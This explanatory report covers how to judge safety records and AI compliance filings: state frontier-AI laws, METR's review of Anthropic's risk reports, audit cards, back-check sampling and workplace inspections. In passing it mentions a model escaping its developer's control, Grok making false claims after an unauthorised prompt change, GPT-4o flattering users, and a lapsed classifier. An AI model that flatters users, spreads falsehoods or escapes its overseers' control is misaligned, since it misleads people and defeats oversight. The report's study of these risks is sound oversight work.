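Haddon-Cave advises people to keep asking questions such as "What if?" and "Can you show me?". The hospital could put these to the pump company:

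- Does the main claim cover our use? Compare the software version, the patients and the staff in the claim with those on the ward.
- Who helped to find the hazards? Ask for the names of nurses and repair technicians, then ask one of them whether they have ever seen the safety case.
- How many hazards are open or unrated, and how bad could they be? Get the count from the hazard log itself, because a summary may leave it out.
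- What changed when each serious hazard was closed? A new alarm or a lower speed limit is a change to the pump, while a new rating may only be a change to the paperwork.
- Does the protection exist? Pick the worst hazard, find the safeguard that the company relies on, and look at it on a real pump. If there is time for only one question, it should probably be this one.
- Do the numbers fit experience? If the company expects one jammed motor in a million hours, ask the repair workshop how many it saw last year.
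- Who tried to prove the case wrong? Ask what they read, what they found and what the company did about it. If they found nothing, ask to see their notes.
- What would make the company withdraw its claim? A useful answer names something that could happen, such as two overdoses with the same cause, and a person who would have to act on it.
- When did someone last revise it? Compare that date with the date of the pump's latest software update.

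## Judging the compliance filings of AI developers

The three American state laws on the most powerful AI models require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own rules for managing catastrophic risk. They do not require a safety case. The developer's filing is therefore a compliance record, but it measures the developer against rules that the developer chose.

Suppose a similar law required the infusion pump company to publish its procedure for testing doses and follow it. If the procedure called for only one test, for a 70-kilogram adult, the company could run that test before every release, truthfully report that it had done so, and keep selling a pump that gets infants' doses wrong.

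### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists ten topics that these developers must cover in a published framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer applies, and its use of outside assessors. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model, summarising their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

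A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. This is some reason to believe a developer that says "we followed our framework", although the penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company of this size. The ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that reasonably relied on a test that later proved too weak has probably not violated the ban.

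The law doesn't set the thresholds or define how much risk is too much. One developer might treat a model as dangerous once it can help a novice make a weapon, and another only once it can help an expert. The same model could be over the first threshold and under the second, and both filings would be accurate. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone checking whether a model met its developer's rules needs the version of the framework that applied when the developer tested the model.

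The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A complete filing might not mention that a model gave nurses dangerous advice about doses, one patient at a time.

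A clean incident record is weak evidence for a similar reason. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer whose model was stolen could therefore still correctly report no critical incidents.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes amendments that made New York's law very similar to California's and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics, and they have 72 hours to report an incident. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Large developers must also file a statement with a new state office giving their owners, addresses and contacts. That statement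 helps officials find the company but contains no information about whether the company's models are safe.

### Illinois and its annual audit

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require an annual independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework and audit requirements take effect on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts SB 315 with the California and New York laws and parts of the European Union's AI Act, which rely mainly on developers' own disclosures.

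Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, the auditor reads the developer's unredacted documents and reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks. The report must explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's method and name the people who conducted the audit. The lead auditor must sign the report.

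An audit like this could expose a developer that skipped a promised test or failed to address a known problem, so it mostly strengthens links 2, 4 and 5. But the bill doesn't require the auditor to test the model or to judge whether the developer's thresholds are sensible. A developer with a poor framework could get a clean audit by following it.

The auditor's independence also has limits. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and the public and state officials receive a redacted report. Nobody will know how well the audits work until the first ones appear.

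### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show they are meeting those duties.

The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most powerful models. A signatory writes a framework, much as under the American laws, but it must also decide whether each model's risks are acceptable and explain why in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. That makes the report more like a safety case. But the developer still sets most of the criteria for what is acceptable, and the public may see only a summary.

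| Regime | What a compliant filing attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer published a framework, followed it and summarised its risk assessments truthfully | Whether the thresholds and tests were good enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework and a statement of ownership | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | An outside auditor also found substantial compliance | Whether a developer that followed this framework would catch a dangerous model |
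| EU code of practice | The developer judged the model's risks acceptable and gave the regulator its reasons | Whether an independent expert would agree |

### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried something similar on a smaller scale with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites.

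The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool picks 40 per cent of the women who apply and 50 per cent of the men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 could post that result and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for documents posted by 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

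The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such tool, has concluded that the law doesn't cover the tool it uses, or is breaking the law. The audits that did appear are also a poor sample, because an employer that expects a bad result has an extra reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

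Enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The laws on frontier AI leave less room for this, because they define who is covered mainly by revenue and computing power. If a very large AI company had no framework on its website, people would notice. But developers don't always publish how much computing power they used, so an outsider may not know whether a particular model is over the threshold. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

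### What METR found behind a published risk report

A filing can also be incomplete in ways that only someone with inside access would notice. The best example so far comes from METR's reviews of the risk reports Anthropic publishes about its own models.

In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. One problem was a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

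In August Anthropic published a second report, stating that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR read both this report and a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

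The public wording may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would probably have taken "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was fairly sure, and that the figure was still some way below 2.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

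METR published a larger study on the same day as its review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

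These figures do not directly test Anthropic's August claim, because METR measured the whole speed-up in October, while Anthropic had written about the part due to AI some months earlier. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace of progress had doubled, AI alone would then have made it about 1.8 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's public wording. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic expressed more doubt in private than in public.

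Outsiders can't check most of what these filings say. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but a company hiding an embarrassing detail could give it too.

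Several facts still favour METR's account. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It openly disagreed with the company and listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that person's work.

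There are other reasons for some caution. METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

A company with the right to redact a review doesn't always use it. Anthropic could veto or redact Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it removed nothing. That review was much lighter, though, and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it may have contained less that the company wanted to keep secret. A reader should therefore find out what a reviewer saw as well as what the company removed. California's law helps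 a little, because developers that redact a required document must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years.

### When the model changes after testing

Even an accurate filing describes a model only as it was on a particular date. All three state laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but they leave each developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when a change is substantial. The developer therefore has considerable influence over when link 6 needs to be checked again.

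Small changes to a model's system prompt can matter a great deal. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and someone can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, recall that an unauthorised change to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make false claims about a "white genocide". xAI reversed the change. OpenAI also altered GPT-4o's prompt after complaints that the model flattered users. Both models needed further adjustments after these fixes.

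Other companies add their own parts to a developer's model. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe how filters, databases, software tools and stored user preferences can combine to change what a model does. In one example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's messages about late nights and deadlines, another program classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and the chatbot's model responds to that classification. The remark ends up as a formal report to the employer, though no single part has obviously failed.

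If the pump company built an assistant for nurses on top of a developer's model, the developer's transparency report would cover the model but not the assistant. The hospital would need tests of the assistant running with the pump company's prompt and database.

Safeguards can also stop working without anyone changing them on purpose. A blog commentary on the second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it and revised one of its earlier risk judgements as a result. During that time, a filing that described the classifiers as fully working would have been wrong, even if written in good faith.

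A reader can at least compare the model version, prompt and safeguards in the filing with those in use now. Neumann and colleagues recommend logging each change to the prompt, the reasons for it and who approved it, and repeating the tests after every update. The European code partly covers this, because signatories must update a model's report when they have reason to think that their case for its safety no longer holds.

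### Whether the law should require a process or a result

Defenders of these laws argue that governments can't set a limit on something nobody knows how to measure. There is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is, and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. A law can still require developers to write down what they will do, do it, and tell the truth about it. Coglianese and Lazer made much the same case for management-based rules in food safety and other industries.

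California deliberately limited the law's scope. In 2024 the governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and a California State Assembly analysis describes its successor, SB 53, as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety. Supporters see the law as a critical first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Process duties also create evidence that would not otherwise exist. If a developer publishes a threshold, critics can argue that it is too high. California's law protects staff who assess these risks when they report their employer's violations of the law to the state's Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Someone who saw a test being skipped could therefore contradict the filing.

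Critics reply that a regulator may end up certifying what a developer meant to do. Neumann and colleagues warn of "certification of intent rather than performance" in proposals to judge models by their system prompts. They want safety assessments to examine, at a minimum, what a system produces. They are not writing about these four regimes, but a framework is also largely a statement of intentions.

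The criticism is only partly fair to these laws. Illinois will have an outsider check whether a developer followed its framework, which is a question about what the developer did. But none of the state laws requires an independent judgement of whether the framework was good enough. In Bromley and Powell's terms, the laws mostly address the policy–practice gap and leave the means–ends gap open.

Requiring a test of results would not solve the problem either, because a weak evaluation can pass a dangerous model, and developers can tune their models to a test they know in advance. New York City chose an exact measure, and people still dispute whether it reveals much about discrimination. The disagreement is about whether an imperfect compulsory test would do more good by catching the worst models than harm by making the rest look safer than they are. The answer probably depends on the risk.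 A compulsory test makes more sense for a common harm that evaluators can provoke reliably than for a rare catastrophe.

As a middle course, lawmakers could require developers to publish what their tests can detect, such as how often a test catches a model known to be dangerous, without first agreeing on a measure of safety. Bogen, who has seen companies go ahead even after assessments identified a problem, adds that policymakers should decide beforehand what will follow from each possible finding.

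### What audit cards would add

Staufer and colleagues, whose scores of evaluation reports showed how little readers learn about access and resources, propose a fixed format for this kind of information. They call it an audit card. A developer or outside evaluator could publish it separately or put it in an existing document such as a system card. The card has six headings:

| Heading | What a reader of a filing would learn |
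|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and track record |
| What | Whether they tested the model alone or the whole product, and what would make the result out of date |
| How | The procedure, and why a given score supports the conclusion |
| Access and resources | Whether safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing power the evaluators had |
| Integrity | Who chose the evaluators and how they were paid |
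| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the methods, and how to report a mistake |

The evaluators would also have to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings. Staufer and colleagues found integrity the worst reported of these six headings, with an average score of 0.15 out of 2. Of the 20 reports, 17 contained nothing about it. Only three gave any information about the evaluators' backgrounds.

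METR's November assessment discloses much of what a card would require, including its staffing, access, funding and a conflict of interest. Those details let an outsider judge how far to trust conclusions whose evidence is mostly redacted. Illinois's audit reports will also include some of what the card would require, since they must name the auditors and describe conflicts of interest and methods. But the Senate's text does not require them to state the fee, how the developer chose the auditor, or when the findings expire.

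The expiry conditions would be especially useful in a filing. Staufer and colleagues suggest that further training, a change in the system's components or a new use could make an evaluation outdated. If a developer listed such conditions before release, a customer could check them against the change log, and the developer would find it harder to decide afterwards that an inconvenient change was not "substantial".

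Someone can still fill in a card carelessly or dishonestly. Under the scoring that Staufer and colleagues used, an evaluator who admits that nobody reviewed the work, and explains why, can even get full marks for that heading. But if a developer tested a model for only one afternoon, with its safeguards on, and reported that it stayed below the danger threshold, a reader with an honest card would know to give that result very little weight.

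## Re-checking a sample and repairing the record

An audit card is still the evaluators' own account of their work. Someone with access to the system can test that account with a back-check, which estimates how much of the record is wrong by repeating a sample of the checks.

Suppose the infusion pump company tests the dose accuracy of every pump before it leaves the factory. Its record for the year has 1,000 entries, each giving a serial number, a measured error and a pass or fail. A group of hospitals wants to know whether to believe the record, and the company agrees to let an outside laboratory retest some of the pumps.

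### How to run a back-check

Survey researchers have worked out the procedure in detail, because an interviewer who is supposed to visit a distant household can save the journey by inventing the answers. IPA's *Backchecks*, a guide from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, tells teams to send a second interviewer to some of the same households with a short selection of the same questions. Adapted to the pumps, the steps are:

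1. List everything that someone should have checked. The laboratory should pick pumps from the factory's list of serial numbers, because a pump that nobody tested may have no entry in the test record. Financial auditors have the same problem. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the board that oversees audits of US-listed companies, warns that sampling recorded items will not reveal omitted ones.
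2. Decide in advance what counts as a disagreement. Two honest measurements of one pump will differ slightly. IPA gives the example of allowing a five-year difference in a person's age but none in their gender.
3. Choose entries at random, after the original testers have finished. The testers should know that back-checks happen, but not which pumps the laboratory will pick.
4. Send different people, and don't show them the first results. IPA wants back-checkers to have the same training as the interviewers but to work as a separate team.
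5. Repeat the check soon, and without warning. IPA found that the time since the original interview was the strongest predictor of disagreements. Pumps wear too, so a bad reading a year later may not be the tester's fault.
6. Compare the results, including the entries that nobody can re-check. If the company can't find a pump, the laboratory should ordinarily count its entry as false, as auditors do when they can't examine an item in a test of a company's controls.

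A simple random sample can leave some testers out. If 50 testers made 20 entries each, re-checking 50 entries at random would miss about 18 testers. IDR's *Ensuring data quality in large scale field surveys* describes a team that re-contacted 5 per cent of households at random, found that this didn't capture the errors of individual interviewers, and then took a share of each interviewer's work instead. J-PAL's *Data quality checks*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, recommends back-checking each interviewer at least once and at least 10 per cent of households overall.

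### How many entries to re-check

A fixed percentage is easy to remember, but the number of re-checks matters more than the percentage. If a share f of the entries is false, a randomly chosen entry has a chance of 1 − f of being true. The chance that n of them are all true is (1 − f)^n, so:

chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A sample of n re-checks has at least a 95 per cent chance of including a false entry if (1 − f)^n is 0.05 or less, where f is the fraction of entries that are false. The smallest such n is log 0.05 ÷ log (1 − f), rounded up. If 10 per cent of entries are false, the formula gives 28.4, so 29 re-checks are needed.

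The formula assumes that the laboratory chooses at random and, above all, that a re-check exposes every false entry it lands on. If it exposes only a share d of them, f × d replaces f, and the numbers grow quickly:

| Share of entries that are false | Re-checks needed if each exposes a false entry | If half do | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
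| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

The last column shows a realistic case. Suppose a tester invented some of the passes, and nine in ten of those pumps happen to be accurate. A re-test that gives only a pass or a fail will match nine of every ten invented entries. Comparing the measured errors would expose more of them, because an invented error of 4.2 per cent will seldom match a real reading. A re-check exposes nothing if the pump's software detects the test.

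Auditors use nearly the same figure as the table. In an example from the PCAOB, finding no deviations in 60 items lets an auditor conclude that the true deviation rate is probably below 5 per cent. The pump company's 1,000 entries could still include almost 50 false ones at that rate. If the sample contains one false entry, it takes 93 re-checks to support the same conclusion.

Once a record is long, its length hardly changes the number of re-checks needed, so 59 would also be enough for a million entries. A short record needs a much larger share of its entries re-checked. If one line of the twenty-line release checklist is false, someone has to repeat 19 lines to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. It makes more sense to pick the few lines that protect patients from the worst harm and repeat all of those.

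### Estimating the false pass rate

A false entry shows that the record has a problem, but the hospitals also need to know how often faulty pumps are recorded as passing. To find out, the laboratory has to re-test pumps that failed as well as pumps that passed.

Suppose the record shows 950 passes and 50 failures. The laboratory re-tests 100 of the passes and finds 8 faulty pumps, then re-tests 25 of the failures and finds 20 faulty pumps. At those rates, about 76 of the pumps that passed and 40 of those that failed are faulty. The factory's test therefore passed about 76 of 116 faulty pumps, a false pass rate of about 66 per cent.

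A company could truthfully report that 92 per cent of its passes held up, because most of the pumps were fine to begin with. But the likelihood ratio of a pass is only about 1.5, since the test passed most of the faulty ones. The estimate is also rough, as chance variation in the 100 re-tested passes alone would allow a false pass rate of anywhere from about 45 to 78 per cent.

### What to do with the rest of the record

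Correcting the eight entries would barely improve the record, since the laboratory checked only 100 of the 950 passes and the other 850 presumably include about 68 more faulty pumps. The next step depends on why the entries are wrong. J-PAL notes that a disagreement may come from a careless interviewer, a confusing question or an answer that really changed, and that it can be hard to tell which.

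IPA's guide gives an example plan for questions whose answers should never change, such as a person's gender. If more than 10 per cent of the answers in one interview differ, the interviewer gets a warning. At 20 to 30 per cent, the interviewer and back-checker go back to the household together to find out who was wrong. If it was the interviewer, the team audits three more of that person's interviews from the same week, and if any is as bad, it audits the whole batch and redoes the bad ones. An interviewer who has two interviews with at least 40 per cent wrong answers loses the job.

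For the pumps, the laboratory could start by sorting the false passes by tester, date and test bench. If all eight came from one bench with a faulty sensor, the company should re-test every pump from that bench. If they came from one tester who invented readings, the company should redo all of that tester's work, including checks of other kinds. Under the PCAOB standard, fraud likewise ordinarily calls for a broader look at what else may be wrong than an honest error does. If the false entries are scattered among testers and benches, the hospitals should treat all the remaining passes as weak evidence until someone repeats the checks.

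### Other repairs and how they fail

Airports routinely use planted defects to test whether a check works. Real bombs are so rare that a security officer could miss every one for years without anyone noticing, so software adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags. The airport records the share each officer catches. EU rules require officers at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they score too low.

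The method depends on the planted threats looking realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers at a European airport rated 600 images containing planted threats. They judged about a third to look artificial or to show an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65 per cent of the images that showed loose items in a tray and 8 per cent of those that showed a bag. Officers at the airport caught 88 per cent of planted threats on average, but they may catch fewer real ones. Planting also makes threats more common, which by itself helps people notice them.

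One officer's score can also mislead if it comes from too few tests. An officer who catches 22 of 25 planted threats has scored 88 per cent too, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 69 to 97 per cent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling enough results and using a large set of images that represents the items officers have to find. The pump company could add a few badly calibrated pumps to the testers' queue, giving them errors like those that real faults cause. Someone would have to make sure that those pumps never reached a ward.

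Automatic recording makes it harder to mark a check as done when it never happened. *Better Survey Data* compared many ways of spotting poor interviews and found that a timer and a light review of randomly chosen audio recordings were among the most informative. A test bench could likewise log when each test started and ended and what it measured. But a log mostly shows that an activity took place. It could show that the low-battery test ran for six hours even if nobody listened for the alarm. As with AI agents' reports, a log helps only if someone compares it with the claims and the people making those claims can't edit it.

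A form that accepts "no" without penalty would have removed much of the pressure on the Toronto nurses to tick early. But such a form can encourage false "no" answers if "no" saves work. J-PAL tells researchers to watch for interviewers who falsely record "no" to questions where a "yes" would lead to several more questions. So "no" should take about as much effort as "yes", and someone has to read the answers and act on them.

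Auditors have less reason to be lenient when the company they audit doesn't choose or pay them, and the Gujarat experiment is good evidence that changing the whole arrangement improves their reports. But independent auditors aren't necessarily skilled. One who uses a shallow test will honestly pass an unsafe pump, and one who returns to the same factory every year may grow friendly with its staff.

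People like to compare the record with outcomes because they can skip the paperwork. If hospitals report many wrong doses from pumps with perfect test records, the records are poor evidence. The comparison is useless for rare disasters, because safe and unsafe systems will both usually have a clean history. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, about the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), makes this point about firms with low injury rates. Some report inaccurately, and others have hazards that haven't yet caused grave harm.

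Outcome figures also depend on record-keeping. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) notes that OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars in the late 1980s for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. Taken at face value, those figures would suggest that the fines made factories more dangerous.

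### Whether outside checking makes workplaces safer

Levine mainly discusses a study of workplace inspections in California that he did with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. From 1996 to 2006, the state's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Random selection makes the effect of inspections easier to measure, because many other inspections follow a recent accident or safety complaint, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway.

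The researchers compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that inspectors had not visited. They used workers' compensation claims to count injuries because an inspection can lead a firm to keep fuller injury logs. Inspected firms had an estimated 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than they would have had without an inspection, and their injury costs were 26 per cent lower. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales.

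Levine compares the study to a clinical trial, which is slightly too generous. The US Department of Labor notes, in a review under the same title, that the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw but weren't selected. They had to pick comparison firms by industry, region and size, so the department rates the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate".

A later federal trial selected workplaces truly at random from a much larger sample and found a smaller apparent effect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, which funded the trial, reports on 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by an estimated 3 per cent over about four years, just short of statistical significance. For the workplaces that inspectors visited, the estimate was 4 per cent.

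The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives 9 per cent over five years. The longer period may explain some of the difference. Inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the comparison workplaces within the next three years, which may explain some of it too, because those visits would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the benefit. One advantage of the smaller figure is that the researchers fixed that analysis in advance. Together, the studies suggest that an inspection makes a dangerous workplace safer, probably by less than a tenth.

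These inspectors visited the workplace and could order changes, so the results don't show that a back-check of paperwork alone would prevent injuries. They do help with deciding where to send people, because Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most. A back-checker can also add suspicious entries, such as tests that should take six hours but took ten minutes, to the random sample. The back-checker should count the two groups separately, because including the suspicious entries would exaggerate the share of the record that is false.

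### What a safety certificate is worth

Research on OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing workplace health and safety, gives buyers a reason not to ignore safety certificates altogether, even though records can fail in many ways. The standard is a good test case because it requires firms to adopt procedures but sets no limit on injuries.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification data from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, a selection effect. The researchers then compared changes at certified workplaces with changes at similar uncertified ones, and estimated that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20 per cent.

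*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) followed 805 Danish workplaces that gained certification and 12,297 that did not. The first group already had 14 per cent fewer severe accidents two years before certification, and the difference was 15 per cent three years after it. The study found no reduction from certification in severe accidents or in reportable accidents overall.

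The studies may disagree partly because their counts began at different times. A firm may fix its machines while preparing for the certificate, and a comparison that begins after the preparation will not include that benefit. Dyreborg and colleagues accept that this could explain the early gap just as well as selection could.

Certified workplaces were safer on average in both countries, so a customer choosing a supplier has little need to know which explanation is right. A regulator considering making the certificate compulsory does need to know, because if the difference exists only because safer firms choose to apply, forcing the rest to apply would not reduce injuries.

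Some selection effects come only from luck. Levine gives the example of an OSHA programme that firms can join only if their injury rate is below their industry's average. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some of the firms will have below-average injury rates by chance. Only those firms can join, so the members will look safe and much improved. An advantage that comes from luck should fade, but the Danish gap was about the same size five years later.

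A gap of 14 or 20 per cent is still weak evidence about any single firm. If an ordinary workplace has ten severe accidents in a given period, a certified one would have eight or nine on average, and many uncertified firms will have fewer than that. Neither study shows that certified firms have a lower risk of a rare catastrophe.

### The cost in extra paperwork

Every repair so far adds to someone's workload. Safety staff who already spend their mornings on forms could reasonably object that a back-check, a log and an independent auditor will take even more time from the work that prevents accidents.

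Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, offer some evidence for this objection. They held long discussions with 29 construction safety experts and spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 American building sites. They define clutter as the part of a safety activity that takes time and attention without making the work safer. One crew began its first meeting at 6:25 and started the job at 9:25, after three meetings. A worker described an online hazard form that took 45 minutes and had many steps that didn't apply to the job. Someone else received a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read, and thought people kept filing them because managers wanted the numbers.

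Clutter builds up because requirements are easier to add than to remove. After an accident, managers add a form or send everyone for retraining, but few organisations regularly check whether older forms are still useful. A repair to a compliance record could easily add another requirement that stays in place without review.

The study relies on workers' and managers' opinions of what is useful and didn't measure whether removing clutter prevents injuries. A form can annoy the person who fills it in and still help someone else. The Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports that cutting paperwork on a water company's building sites raised productivity, but that is a trade body's account of one programme of routine work.

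The objection is strongest against repairs that add a step to every entry. If the pump company asked a second person to sign each of its 1,000 tests, at five minutes a signature, that would take 83 hours a year, and the second signer might never look at a pump. Re-testing 59 pumps at an hour each would take 59 hours and give the hospitals an estimate of how often the record is wrong. The company could replace the second signature with these re-tests and save about 24 hours.

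Before dropping a check that might matter, the company can test whether it catches anything, without waiting for a patient to be harmed. It could plant the same faults in two batches of pumps, leave the check out for one batch chosen at random, and count how many faults the testers find in each. If the check doesn't help them find the kinds of faults it is meant to catch, the company has a good reason to remove it.
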